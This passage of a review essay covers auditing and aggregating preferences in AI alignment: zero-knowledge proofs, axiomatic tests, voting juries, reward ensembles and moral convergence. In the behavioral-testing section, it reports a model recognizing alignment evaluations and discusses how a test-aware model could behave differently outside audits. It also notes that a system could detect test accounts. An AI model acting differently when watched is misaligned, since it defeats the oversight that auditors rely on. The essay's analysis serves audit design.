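The proof begins with the committed dataset, so it can't show whether the ballots are genuine. The training program includes a fingerprint of the code that prepared the data, but the proof doesn't rerun that code. A developer could also train ten times with different filters and publish the proof for the run it liked best, unless it had to register its commitments in advance.

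Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to tie a model to its dataset without proving the training. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model and commits to $\Delta W_j$, the change in the weights of each layer $j$. A hash function turns the secret random numbers that seal the signature and the description into a vector $v_j$, and the developer computes

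$$B_j = \langle \Delta W_j, v_j \rangle,$$

the sum of the products of their entries. The proof shows that the authority signed the description, that $\Delta W_j$ is the difference between the old and new weights, and that $B_j$ is correct.

A developer could obtain a signed dataset, train on something else, and pass every check in Namazi and colleagues' scheme, because $B_j$ can be computed for any change in the weights, whatever caused it. The formal security theorem doesn't exclude this, since under its definition a proof is forged only if the authority never signed the dataset's description. A valid proof therefore doesn't establish that the model learned from the signed data, although Namazi and colleagues conclude that it does. The signature is the part worth borrowing, because if an independent body collected the ballots and signed them, the developer couldn't alter them afterwards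 without detection.

The reported proving times are also confusing. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 biomedical questions and reports a proving time of 1.45 seconds for 32 layers on a laptop, but lists 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems, without explaining the difference. The times for 8, 16 and 32 layers are identical to those for one, two and three datasets, although these should be different experiments.

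Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give up on training and prove a score. The order of events is what makes the score meaningful:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer proves what the committed model scores on them.

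The weights are fixed before the developer sees the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The time required doesn't depend on how long training took. For a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and verification takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of a model's main operations on synthetic data, so a complete run could take longer.

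The developer also has to compute the commitment once for each model, which takes 124–142 seconds per billion parameters on the single graphics processor that the team used. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half.

An auditor could choose pairs of responses that people had voted on and demand proof of how the model ranks them. With direct preference optimization, each pair requires two evaluations of the trained model and two of the starting model. For a model with 13 billion parameters and responses of 512 tokens, this takes almost 9 minutes per pair, or about 44 hours for 300 pairs. This is slow but feasible, and the auditor never sees the weights. However, the proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, and the developer still has to show that users are talking to the model it committed to.

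| System | What it proves | Size of model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Each training step followed the announced program on committed data | Not stated | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| ZKPROV | An authority signed the dataset's description, and the weights changed by a committed amount | 8 billion parameters | 1.45 or 122 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model's score on texts that the auditor chose | 1.1–1.5 billion or 13 billion parameters | 41–59 or 131 seconds per text |

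The times for Verifiable Fine-Tuning look surprisingly low next to the others, because a training step includes both the forward calculation that zkLLMPoT proves and a backward one, for a whole batch of longer texts. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with only 10 million parameters. LoRA reduces the work, but Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from using a small model. Until someone repeats the measurement on a named model, an auditor shouldn't assume that step-by-step proofs are practical for large models.

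### Testing behavior against axioms

An auditor with no access to ballots or weights can still test what the model does. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating the whole AI system as a voting rule. It takes a user's input $X$ and the stated preferences $P_1, \dots, P_n$ of the people affected, and returns an output:

$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) = Y.$$

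In one example, a chatbot helps school students choose a degree. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents want information about scholarships, and each university wants its own courses to be prominent.

Nobody can prove that such a complicated system always satisfies an axiom, but an auditor can count how often it fails. Take participation, the axiom that stating a preference should never get someone an answer they like less. In symbols, for every person $i$,

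$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) \succeq_i f(X, P_1, \dots, P_{i-1}, P_{i+1}, \dots, P_n),$$

where $\succeq_i$ means that person $i$ likes the left-hand output at least as much. (The published formula has the two sides the wrong way round.) The auditor runs the system with and without each person's preferences and records how often the axiom fails.

Unanimity is harder to test, because the auditor would have to compare the system's answer with every other possible answer. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing it with a sample of alternatives, or with the answer the system gives when it receives no preferences. If everyone prefers the answer given without preferences, then including their preferences has made the result worse for all of them.

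Some axioms are too easy to satisfy. For example, a system that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity, the axiom that a rule should not depend on who cast which ballot, because it treats everyone equally. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest looking for people or groups that the system disregards over a long series of decisions, such as a university that never appears in a chatbot's answers even though it offers suitable courses.

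They report no tests of real systems, and ordinary RLHF doesn't quite fit their framework. Annotators' preferences enter during training, so testing participation would mean retraining the model without one annotator's ballots. An auditor can more easily test whether the model's choices match the declared rule.

Suppose a developer says that its model follows the Borda count. An auditor draws 100 prompts at random from users' conversations, has a panel rank the same few responses to each, works out the Borda winner for each prompt, and checks whether the model gives that response the highest probability. If it does so on 95 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is about 89% to 98%.

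The result applies only to prompts like those sampled, so a result from conversations about cooking would not apply to politics. A mismatch could also mean that the panel's opinions differ from those of the original annotators, in which case the model may have followed the rule perfectly.

A high rate of agreement doesn't show which rule the model follows either. If the Borda and Copeland rules pick the same winner on 95% of prompts, a model that follows the Copeland rule exactly will also match the Borda count about 95% of the time. To tell the rules apart, the auditor needs prompts on which they disagree, such as any with the 51-to-49 pattern of ballots. If the model favored the Borda winner on all of 20 such prompts, that would be strong evidence against the Copeland rule. But the auditor can't use these chosen prompts to estimate how often the model follows the rule in general, so a good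 test also needs a random sample.

Behavioral tests also assume that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model changed its behavior, but a model that recognizes tests could follow the declared rule on the auditor's 100 prompts and depart from it elsewhere. The confidence interval doesn't account for that possibility. Committing to the weights in advance doesn't help, because the committed model still sees the test prompts. Sampling responses from logs of real conversations would be safer, provided that users consent and the auditor can trust the logs.

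### Keeping the vote separate

Most of these difficulties arise because standard training dissolves the vote into billions of parameters. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, keeps it as a separate step that runs each time the model answers. The system first learns a small set of shared reward functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from many people's comparisons, together with a few weights for each person. Person $n$'s own reward model is the weighted sum

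$$R_n(y) = w_{n1}v_1(y) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(y).$$

To answer a prompt, a language model writes several candidate responses. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the responses, and an ordinary voting rule determines the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, because near-duplicate responses don't change its result, but a developer can substitute another rule without retraining anything.

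This design uses the Bradley–Terry model only to estimate one person's preferences at a time, so it doesn't average away disagreements between people. It also makes the count easy to check. Suppose a jury of 100 produces the 51-to-49 ballots. Anyone with the rankings can confirm by hand that A wins under instant runoff and B wins under the Borda count. If the developer announced one rule and used the other, anyone who recounted the ballots would see the fraud. An auditor can also test participation by removing one juror and counting again.

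Updating the system also takes little work, because new participants answer some of the original questions and the system learns only their weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. A proof of concept used simulated annotators with the moral views of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Both the make-up of the jury and the choice of voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Because the annotators were simulated, the demonstration can't show how faithfully the personal reward models represent real people.

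Even when the count is open, people can influence the result by controlling the language model, which determines the candidates the jury sees, or by selecting the jury, which determines whose opinions count. The shared reward functions are also parts of a neural network that nobody can check by hand. They are fixed after the initial training, so if the first participants all agreed about an issue, there may be no way to weight the functions to express a later disagreement about it.

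When the ballots and the rule are both visible, a developer can go further and justify a particular outcome from axioms. Olivier Cailloux and Ulle Endriss showed in 2016 how to build step-by-step arguments of this kind, in which every step applies an axiom to a specific set of ballots. The 51-to-49 ballots illustrate the idea. To argue for B, divide the voters into 47 pairs and two groups of three:

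- Each pair has one voter who ranks A, B, C and one who ranks B, C, A. B comes first once and second once, a better record than A's first and last or C's second and last, so B should win.
- Each group of three has two voters who rank A, B, C and one who ranks B, C, A. Two voters put A one place above B, and one puts B two places above A. If these cancel out, A and B tie.

By an axiom called reinforcement, if some options win or tie for first in every group, those options should win overall. Only B qualifies.

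The argument for A is shorter. A beats both other options by majority, and a Condorcet winner should always win.

Each argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. Supporters of A will object that two of the three voters prefer A, and that C's position between B and A on the third ballot shouldn't make up for this. This complaint is more precise than calling the system biased, and people could debate it or vote on it. Dominik Peters and colleagues proved in 2020 that any result of the Borda count has such a justification, and that the number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of options. With the handful of candidates in a jury system, the justification is short enough to read. It shows that the result follows from the ballots and the axioms, but takes both as given.

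### What all five methods would leave unchecked

Even if a developer used all of these methods together, the choice of annotators would remain almost entirely unverified. No proof or test described here can show whether the people behind the ballots were real, met the stated criteria and answered freely, or whether the developer rejected applicants whose opinions it disliked. If an independent body provided a signature, auditors would have to check how that body recruits instead.

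A commitment would protect the ballot record only from changes made afterward, so an auditor would still need annotators' receipts to detect votes that were omitted or invented earlier. Filtering and labeling would also stay hidden unless the commitment covered the raw votes and the proof covered the code that processed them. Otherwise, a developer could reduce the ballots to majority labels, commit only to those labels, and truthfully prove that it had trained on all of them.

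A separate vote would settle whether the developer applied the announced rule, at least to the jury's rankings. The auditor would check the reward models' fit only on the texts they tried.

Policy training is the hardest step to verify for large models. Proofs of every training step exist only for LoRA fine-tuning, and a frontier developer trains many more parameters over several stages, any of which can change how the model treats the matters people voted on. Proving that each answer comes from the committed model would also be slow. Namazi and colleagues list a proving time of 620 seconds for zkLLM, a system built for this. In ordinary conversations, users would therefore still have to trust whoever runs the servers.

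## Whether one agreed objective is achievable

An audit can confirm that a model follows its announced objective even if half the public rejects that objective. Whether people could agree on an objective depends on what they would be agreeing about, and writers on alignment have at least three things in mind. The 51-to-49 ballots help to distinguish them.

- **Outcomes.** All 100 annotators rank B above C, so they agree that a model shouldn't answer C when it could answer B.
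- **Procedure.** The 49 annotators who like A least might still accept it because a majority chose it and they consider majority votes fair.
- **Reflection.** If those 49 dislike A because of a factual mistake, they might come to prefer it after learning more.

Ballots can directly show agreement on outcomes, but not whether the losers accept the procedure. Nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection.

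### A minimum that nearly everyone accepts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) looks for principles that people can share without sharing a morality. The political philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. One of Gabriel's candidates is human rights, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People who disagree about morality can endorse the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons.
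2. Human rights have this kind of support. Some people defend them because they hold human life sacred and others because rights promote welfare, and there are defenses in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.
3. A model that follows principles people already endorse doesn't impose one group's values on another.
4. Developers can therefore align a model with human rights despite moral disagreement.

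The second premise is the doubtful one, as Gabriel recognizes. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give a model little guidance about what to do. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics codes by Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these words mean and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, had little part in them. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

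Even if everyone accepted a minimum standard, it would exclude some responses without ranking the rest. On the 51-to-49 ballots, it could exclude C, but the developer would still need a voting rule to choose between A and B.

### Aspirations instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would set the minimum without counting preferences. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they compare responses, they tend to favor the one that agrees with them. Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should train AI toward people's aspirations, because the preferences people show in comparisons are worse.

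Their proposal makes competence the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limits on how a model may pursue it. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie would make the treatment work better. Within these limits it should adapt to local conventions and to real differences in values, such as how much weight to give family obligations in career advice. (Kazeev and Phan make an exception for imperial units, "an offense against science and common sense".)

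Kazeev and Phan cite surveys of values around the world to show what faithful aggregation would reproduce. Roughly 30% of adults think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe on the job is never justifiable. They also count well over two billion adults in countries where majorities reject homosexuality, but this total includes adults who disagree with the majority. Some of their other figures don't measure values. For example, most respondents in four Arab countries say that people commonly get jobs through connections, but this doesn't mean they think hiring should work that way.

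The proposed minimum can be criticized as a product of one culture, and Kazeev and Phan accept that any defense of it comes from some tradition. They reply that each part can be judged by something other than approval: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself treats as probable, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is a good reply for questions of fact.

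This minimum excludes much less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They say that their commitments would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but a parent who wants a child to marry within their caste need not believe anything false, lie to anyone or break a law. By their own test, a value that breaches none of the limits and that no external benchmark refutes is a legitimate difference to which a model should adapt. Excluding the parent's preference requires a further moral principle, such as equal treatment, which no external benchmark establishes. People's aspirations also differ. For example, one person may aspire to be devout and another to be free of religion.

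### A fair procedure

People who can't agree on results may still agree on how to reach them. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) assume that an AI's behavior needs a justification that the people it affects could accept. They argue that telling a model to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't provide one in a society with many moral views, and that these targets leave too much undecided when several parties are involved. They conclude that the right target is whatever principles come out of a fair process, because the process gives even those who dislike the result a reason to accept it.

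Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask whether current methods give people a good reason to accept an AI's decision on a morally controversial question. People might defer to the AI because it probably knows better, as they defer to a pilot, or they might accept its decision as they accept the result of an election they lost. Schuster and Kilov think either kind of reason would be enough, but argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on a constitution provide neither.

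The case for deferring to a crowd often rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Biopsies can show how often dermatologists judge moles correctly, but we have no comparable test to show whether people are right more than half the time about a moral controversy.

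Schuster and Kilov argue that being able to contribute opinions isn't enough to make a decision legitimate, which counts against accepting the result as people accept an election's. Having one system decide for everyone can also concentrate risk on particular groups. Human drivers react to an unavoidable crash in different ways, so the risk falls somewhat at random, whereas a fleet of self-driving cars with one policy would put the same kinds of people at risk every time.

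This argument counts against existing methods more than against agreement on procedure. Schuster and Kilov allow that a procedure people had actually agreed on could give the losers a reason to accept the outcome. There is also some evidence that the right procedure narrows disagreement. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Some participants chose a principle for an AI behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in the group. They chose principles that favored the worst-off more often than the others did, and more often stood by that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference, rather than political orientation or attitudes to risk.

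The veil shifted people's choices without making them unanimous, and philosophers who use it also disagree about the result. Rawls thought that people behind it would protect whoever ends up worst off. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up everyone's utility, imagined people with an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would maximize average utility. In the earlier strong-majority example, maximizing the average means producing A every time, while protecting the worst-off means producing B 90% of the time.

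### The regress of rules

Choosing a voting procedure requires a procedure too. Suppose the 100 annotators vote on whether to use the Copeland rule, which would pick A, or the Borda count, which would pick B. If they have seen the ballots, A's 51 supporters will vote for Copeland and the other 49 for Borda, so Copeland wins and the vote only repeats the original dispute. Someone on the losing side might argue that such an important choice should need two-thirds support. The group would then have to vote on that as well. Gabriel mentions this "prospect of regress" as a difficulty for voting on principles.

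In general, a voting rule cannot justify itself by winning under its own procedure. Suppose voters rank rules by the outcomes those rules would produce. The economist Semih Koray showed in 2000 that if a rule treats all options alike, respects unanimity and always selects itself from any list of rivals, it is a dictatorship.

People may also care about the rule for its own sake. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, model a decision as a combination of ballots, a rule and an outcome, and let each person accept or reject the whole combination. Some people care only whether the outcome fits the ballots, while others insist on a particular rule. Abramowitz and Mattei show that there may be no single rule that is the most widely accepted for every possible set of ballots.

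Their abstract example can be restated with a chatbot that answers either bluntly or gently. Ann accepts any rule that makes it do what the ballots favor. Ben accepts only the rule "always blunt", and Cleo only the rule "always gentle". The table lists who accepts each decision.

| Rule | If the ballots favor blunt answers | If the ballots favor gentle answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always blunt | Ann and Ben | Ben |
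| Always gentle | Cleo | Ann and Cleo |
| Follow the ballots | Ann | Ann |

If the ballots favor blunt answers, "always blunt" pleases two people, and if they favor gentle answers, "always gentle" does. A developer who switches between these rules to please two people each time is following the ballots, which only Ann accepts. If the developer tells Ben that it used his rule, it deceives him, because it would have dropped that rule if the ballots had been different.

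Abramowitz and Mattei find the same weakness in a proposal that Franz Dietrich made in 2005 for groups that can't agree on a rule. Each person names a rule, and the group adopts the outcome that most of the named rules would produce. On the 51-to-49 ballots, if three people name Copeland, instant runoff and Borda, A wins because two of the three rules elect it. This is honest if people care only about how outcomes relate to ballots, but it can mislead anyone who cares which rule the group used. Following the majority of the named rules is also a rule that someone had to choose.

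Splitting the problem into yes-or-no questions helps in part. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies decisions based on a sample of people and a sample of issues. When every issue has two options, majority voting on a large enough sample comes close to the result that satisfies the most people on the most issues. When issues have three or more options, impossibility results like Arrow's apply. But most questions about a chatbot's behavior don't come with just two options, and whoever reduces them to two has considerable power over the answer.

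The regress makes it impossible to require a prior vote on every rule, but groups make decisions without meeting that requirement. Different rules often pick the same option, and then nobody has to settle which rule is best. People can also choose a rule before they know the ballots. An annotator who can't tell whether they will be among the 51 or the 49 has to judge the Copeland rule by how it treats majorities and minorities over many questions. And people accept some starting rules out of habit or because the alternative is no decision. No one has voted on a starting rule accepted this way, so a developer who claims public authority for a model should at least publish who chose that rule and why.

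### Agreement after reflection

The most ambitious hope is that disagreement would disappear if people thought things through. Stated in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, bias and poor reasoning.
2. Better information and more reflection would correct these faults.
3. With the faults corrected, people would reach the same conclusions.
4. They would then want to act on those conclusions.

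The first premise is true of many disagreements. In the earlier example of the supplement and the doctor, evidence would change one annotator's mind but not the other's, because a wish to manage without doctors isn't a factual mistake. CEV relies on a weaker version of the argument, since Yudkowsky would have the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether a future society would steer towards a nearly ideal future. This would require most people to reach the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, and see more promise in trade between groups that continue to disagree.

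For example, suppose two equally powerful groups disagree about how a chatbot should handle medicine and politics. One group values getting its way on medicine at 10 and on politics at 1, and the other has the opposite priorities. Settling each subject by coin toss gives each group an expected value of 5.5, while trading gives each group 10. The groups can therefore agree on a policy without agreeing on any value behind it. Trade helps much less when both groups care most about the same subject, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats can ruin it. The fanatics who bargained over torture in the discussion of CEV are an extreme case.

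The best reply to their pessimism is that their standard is very high. People could fail to converge on the best possible future and still agree well enough to train an acceptable chatbot. But trade still requires a common rule, because the groups must first settle what happens if they fail to reach a deal and how much bargaining power each has.

Joel Leibo and colleagues go further in a 2025 paper whose title compares social progress to sewing a "patchy, and polychrome quilt". They think much work on alignment rests on the unstated assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would settle on one ethics. They doubt this "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and consider it unnecessary, since societies have long lived with moral disagreement through conventions and institutions. They want designers to treat lasting disagreement as normal and aim to manage conflict.

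A defender of convergence can answer that nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions, so centuries of disagreement don't refute the axiom. They can also point to slavery, which once had many respectable defenders and now has almost none. This is a fair point about what history can prove, but it gives a developer little help. If no amount of actual disagreement counts against convergence, actual agreement doesn't confirm that people have reached its endpoint. A developer also can't check a model against a consensus that nobody has seen. Gabriel argues more modestly that, because people once accepted grave injustices and we may be making similar mistakes, it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality. A procedure can allow for such mistakes by making its results easy to revise.

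### Evidence of lasting disagreement

PRISM, a dataset on how people judge chatbots that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to profiles of 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The models that ranked highest varied with who was judging. Some of this variation may come from the topics, because participants chose what to discuss and different groups chose different subjects.

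A larger study from 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoids part of this problem. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did. This suggests that ordinary preference data understates disagreement, because annotators who want a kind of answer that no model writes can only choose among other kinds. The team also released nearly 200,000 comparisons.

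Neither dataset shows that the disagreement will last. Showing that would require asking the same questions over decades, as the World Values Survey does. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed its results for 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged, especially on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. Access to information grew enormously over the same period, so the divergence is some evidence against the idea that information alone produces agreement. However, incomes, religion and politics also changed, and having more information isn't the same as reflecting carefully.

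The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, also found some agreement. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants nearly everywhere tended to save more lives over fewer and humans over animals, but they differed in how strongly they favored the young over the old. This is consistent with people sharing a minimum set of values while disagreeing about much beyond it.

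Even one person's values can conflict in ways that would be hard to reduce to a single objective. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences are a poor target partly because some values have no common scale. Someone comparing an honest answer with a kind one may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to the honest answer, such as fixing a clumsy phrase, would make the person prefer it, but often the person is still torn.

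Suppose a person can't decide between an honest answer and a kind one, and still can't after the honest answer is improved. A reward model can't represent this. If the person picks each original answer half the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two the same score. If they prefer the improved honest answer to the original 73% of the time, its score is 1 point higher. The model then has to predict that they will choose the improved answer over the kind one 73% of the time too.

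A chatbot has to say something, so it needs a way to choose even between answers that nobody can rank. In those cases, the choice comes from the developer's tie-breaking method rather than the person's values, and a single score doesn't show which of the two determined it.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer who doubts that people will agree on one objective can keep several. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, or let users steer it towards a particular outlook.

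An ensemble of reward models can support all of these. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that four of them introduced in 2025, which doesn't require sorting annotators into groups. It consists of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_k(y) > r_k(y')\big] = P(y \succ y'),$$

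where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 70% of annotators prefer $y$, then reward functions with 70% of the weight must prefer it too. On the 51-to-49 ballots, one reward function that ranks A, B, C gets a weight of 0.51 and another that ranks B, C, A gets 0.49. Neither is a compromise that misdescribes everyone.

The ensemble can be fairly small. If 100 randomly drawn annotators each supplied a reward function, the ensemble's share on a given pair would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the population's.

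But calibration on pairs doesn't determine which option people like best. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50. The same is true if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. B is nobody's favorite in the first population, and A is nobody's favorite in the second. An ensemble that is perfectly calibrated to one population is also perfectly calibrated to the other, so a system that answers with the favorite of a randomly drawn component could answer half the time with an option that nobody ranks first.

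Several decisions still apply to everyone. The developer has to choose whether the system shows a list of answers, writes a consensus statement, picks the component that best matches the user or draws one at random. Dangerous requests need a common rule whichever option the developer chooses. Suppose components with 3% of the weight would give instructions for a weapon, and the system draws a new component at random for each request. Someone who asks 100 times has a 95% chance of getting the instructions.

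An ensemble makes the reward stage easier to audit because an auditor can check its calibration without knowing who the annotators are. Even with one vote per pair, the auditor can collect the pairs on which the ensemble splits 70 to 30 and see whether about 70% of the votes favored the answer that most of the ensemble prefers. With 400 such votes, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. The final behavior is harder to check because a prompt has no single correct answer, so the auditor needs many answers to the same prompt or trustworthy records of which component produced each answer.

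### A model for each user

Personalization goes further and fits the reward to each user, so users don't have to agree on matters such as tone. Answers that affect other people still need a common rule.

People also need a common rule for how far personalization may go. Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit it. Kazeev and Phan would let a model adapt language, conventions and advice about contested values, but not facts, so a user who distrusts vaccines would get a different tone and the same evidence. Somebody must also choose how the model treats new users, for whom it has no information. Personalization doesn't have to give everyone a separate answer. In Freedman's system, personal reward models vote on shared decisions, so the developer again needs a voting rule.

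A personal model is the easiest aggregator for its user to check, because the user is the only voter, remembers roughly what they asked for and can see whether the answers fit. It is among the hardest for outsiders to check. A developer could tilt millions of private conversations slightly towards a product or a party, and outsiders would have no public answer to compare with the rule. Kazeev and Phan recommend testing whether localized answers stay within the common limits for different groups of users. An auditor could do this with test accounts that state identical preferences but differ in, say, nationality. This would reveal any difference in treatment on the questions tested, provided that the system didn't detect the test accounts.

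### Standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that fit an AI's social role, just as we expect different things of a doctor, a teacher and a comedian. The people with a stake in each role would negotiate its standards. Leibo and colleagues make a related proposal, in which communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, revise those norms over time, and share authority among several centers.

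Giving AI systems specific roles reduces some disagreements. A comedy-writing tool can be rude and a tutor can withhold the answer without anyone having to decide whether AI in general should be rude or withholding. Annotators also don't have to weigh honesty and kindness on one scale for every purpose, because a profession's standards can determine which comes first in a given situation.

Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values may endorse those values when they negotiate. If everyone involved in hiring accepts favoritism, the agreed standards for a hiring assistant might allow it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the negotiation must include everyone with a stake, and the applicants who lose out have one. This answer is strong when the victims have a voice and enough power to use it. But the outcome then depends heavily on who counts as having a stake, which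 the negotiators can't settle among themselves.

Some decisions still have to bind everyone: what no role may permit, who takes part in setting each role's standards, and which standards apply when a request falls between roles. For example, if someone using a comedy-writing tool mentions having chest pain, the tool shouldn't keep applying the standards for comedy.

Written standards for a narrow role are easier to audit than a general reward model. An auditor can test a tutoring system against the rules for tutors, and can ask the fairly small group who negotiated those rules whether the text is what they agreed to. Auditing is harder at the boundaries between roles, because a developer could follow every set of standards while sending awkward questions to whichever role has the most convenient rules. An auditor would therefore also need to check how the system assigns requests to roles.

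The role of general-purpose assistant is the hardest to handle this way, because nearly everyone has a stake in how the assistant behaves. People who disagree about medicine, religion and politics would have to negotiate its standards, and they would need a rule for reaching a decision.
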